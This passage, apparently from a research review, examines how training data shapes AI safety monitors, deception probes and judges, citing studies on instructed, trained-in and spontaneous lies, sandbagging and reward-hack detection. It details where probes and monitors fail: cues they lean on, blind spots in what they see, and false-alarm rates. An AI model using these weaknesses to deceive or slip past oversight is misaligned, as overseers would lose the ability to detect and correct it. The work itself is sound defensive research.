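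Recording the missing fact is a simple way to fix the gap in the repository row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a later version of the classifier receives information about whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. After these and other changes, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though the company warns against taking this as the rate on real traffic. A monitor that sees only part of an agent's activity can miss what the rest would have revealed, however good its training data.

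The other gaps require different training cases. The developer could add logs in which a user approves one action and the agent takes another, show contractors the command outputs for a sample of logs, and ask them to rate severity. The developer could also write pairs of logs that contain the same commands and differ only in the evidence that the target system is real.

### Probes that follow the prompt

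Many deception probes learn from examples made by instructing a model either to be honest or to lie, so the instruction perfectly predicts the label. To test how much this matters, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models answer about 1,500 questions twice, once truthfully as ordinary assistants and once falsely as characters such as a flat-earther.

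In the own-prompt test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the shared-prompt test, both answers follow the character's prompt. An obedience test pairs a correct answer that breaks an instruction with a wrong answer that follows it. For example, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]".

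The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always rates the false answer as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructions to lie or be honest | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
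| The same facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements after the same request | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first two rows fell below chance once the prompt no longer gave the answer away. The probes in the next two rows were trained on examples with matching prompts, and their performance barely dropped, but they failed the obedience test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that they failed because models learn during training to be honest, so in ordinary examples a lie also breaks a rule, and a probe can learn to detect the broken rule.

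The last row shows the results of their fix, which was to add questions in which the prompt demands a false answer. The perfect obedience score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to produce it. The shared-prompt score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the probe had not been trained on any of the characters.

The repair covers only the cues the researchers thought of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two other cue tests but 0.171 on the shared-prompt test, so some other cue must have caused its errors. The results also depend on counting a character's false statements as lies. Smith and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether role-play is deception, and a probe that followed the character's beliefs would be right under some definitions.

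### Instructed, trained and spontaneous lies

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) introduced a probe of the same name and tested it on models trained to lie. They found little evidence that most earlier models of this kind believed anything different from what they said, so they trained 13 of their own. These models stated a hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. One assumed that the user was a woman and chose feminine word forms in French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

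The detectors learned from instructed lies or from contrasting instructions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. Median balanced accuracy was lower on trained-in lies than on instructed lies, falling from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe, from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions, and from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*.

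That last probe had earlier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on fairly realistic tests, such as a model concealing insider trading. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold for raising an alarm. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate, down from at least 96%. The threshold probably also explains part of the failure on trained-in lies, because the probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 there, which means it usually scored lies above honest answers.

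To separate the effect of training from that of the kind of lie, the researchers gave untrained models the gender secret as an instruction. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85, so training had probably caused its decline. The other two probes were still near chance, so they failed on this kind of lie whether it came from training or an instruction. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

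Who wrote the training text also matters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on answers written by people or other models, then applied them to a model's own answers. When they set the probe for an 8-billion-parameter model to catch nearly all lies, it also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Probes trained and used on text from the same source raised far fewer false alarms, even when other models had written all of it. Using the same source for training and monitoring therefore seems to matter more than training on the model's own answers.

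False alarms can make a detector useless even when it catches most lies. For models in the Qwen family, a probe trained on a different dataset caught 90% of lies but flagged over 30% of truthful answers. If 10 of 1,000 answers were lies, a probe with those rates would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 297 truthful answers.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows how the source of training data can blur the labels for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The researchers trained probes on transcripts from a weaker model, whose honest attempts could also look like underperformance compared with those of the stronger models being tested.

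Spontaneous lies seem to make better training data for lie-detection probes than instructed ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 98% on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies scored 89% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies.

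The ability to identify the type of lie transferred much less well. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Each type had come with its own instruction in the training data, so the audit would have predicted that the probe would learn to recognise the instruction instead of the type of lie. However, Luikham tested only one model, and another language model labelled its spontaneous lies.

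Training on a model's own lies does not solve the problem by itself. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models in 12 settings and trained models to recognise their own. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped with deliberately weak chess, which also involves pretending to lack an ability, but training on lies about facts did not help with role-play. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when a second model checked them with fuller information.

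The experiment in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* is evidence to the contrary. It trained a model to admit that an answer was wrong, varying only where the wrong answer came from. Answers the model would never have given worked better than its own mistakes. But admitting a wrong answer is a different task from detecting lies.

### Classifiers and judges

Safety classifiers also learn narrowly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to recognise bad behaviour by other models. Before training on insecure code and similar violations, it missed 59% of test cases of that kind; afterwards, it missed none. But the trained model missed 86% of cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in a coding task.

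The audit would have led us to expect something similar, because insecure code contains recognisable commands, while spotting a loophole requires knowing what the task was meant to achieve. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also finds that leading models struggle much more to detect cheating that depends on context than cheating visible in the code's syntax.

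Auditors can test directly whether a judge relies on a suspected cue. *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) both give a judge answers with invented labels, such as "human", "LLM" or "expert", and then change the labels. If the verdict depends only on the quality of the answers, it should stay the same. Both papers also check whether the judge's explanation mentions the label. Auditors could test a monitor the same way, by showing it the same log several times with a different claim each time about which agent produced it.

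This step is necessary because a classifier may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with a label in its training data, a distinction that *UNMASK* (2026) draws. Answering the audit's fourth question identifies the correlated attributes, and changing them one at a time shows which ones the classifier relies on.

### When the audit's predictions fail

Predictions that information is "absent" from a model are the least reliable. Networks sometimes encode properties that their task doesn't seem to require, which is why the published predictions about mazes and web logs failed. Models can also infer a withheld fact from its consequences, as GPT-3.5 did with the unnamed cities. The monitor in the worked example might infer from a repository's name that it is public.

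Pretraining is probably the most common reason a predicted gap doesn't appear, since most monitors and judges start as language models that already know a lot about code, permission and lying. Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, with no special training, whether an answer was a lie, and got an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. An auditor should therefore apply the five questions to what the special training adds, and test the original model separately.

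Training can hide abilities the original model had. Yang and colleagues' model missed 49% of the coding loopholes before special training, and 70% after training on all 153,581 of their examples, which did not include this kind of behaviour. After training, the model also raised fewer false alarms, so some of the increase in misses may reflect greater caution about flagging anything. Comparing the two versions at the same false alarm rate would show how much ability the model lost in training.

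Staged data can also work better than the audit predicts. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors tuned only on artificial logs could detect misconduct in more realistic ones, although further tuning led to overfitting. A probe trained on 612 simple statements transferred fairly well to the Llama models of Hollinsworth and colleagues, though it raised more false alarms than a probe trained on matching data.

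Even if a prediction of "replaced by a cue" proves correct, the model that a probe reads may still represent the property. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes restricting a probe to a few directions in the activations that another model had judged likely to carry over to new settings. For insider trading, this closed 78% of the performance gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test setting. For sandbagging, it closed 25%. An auditor can check whether the property is represented by training a new probe on cases where only the cue or only the property is present, using the same controls as for places and dates. If the new probe succeeds, the developer may need only a few such cases to repair the detector. If it fails even with plenty of them, the gap is more likely to be in the record itself.
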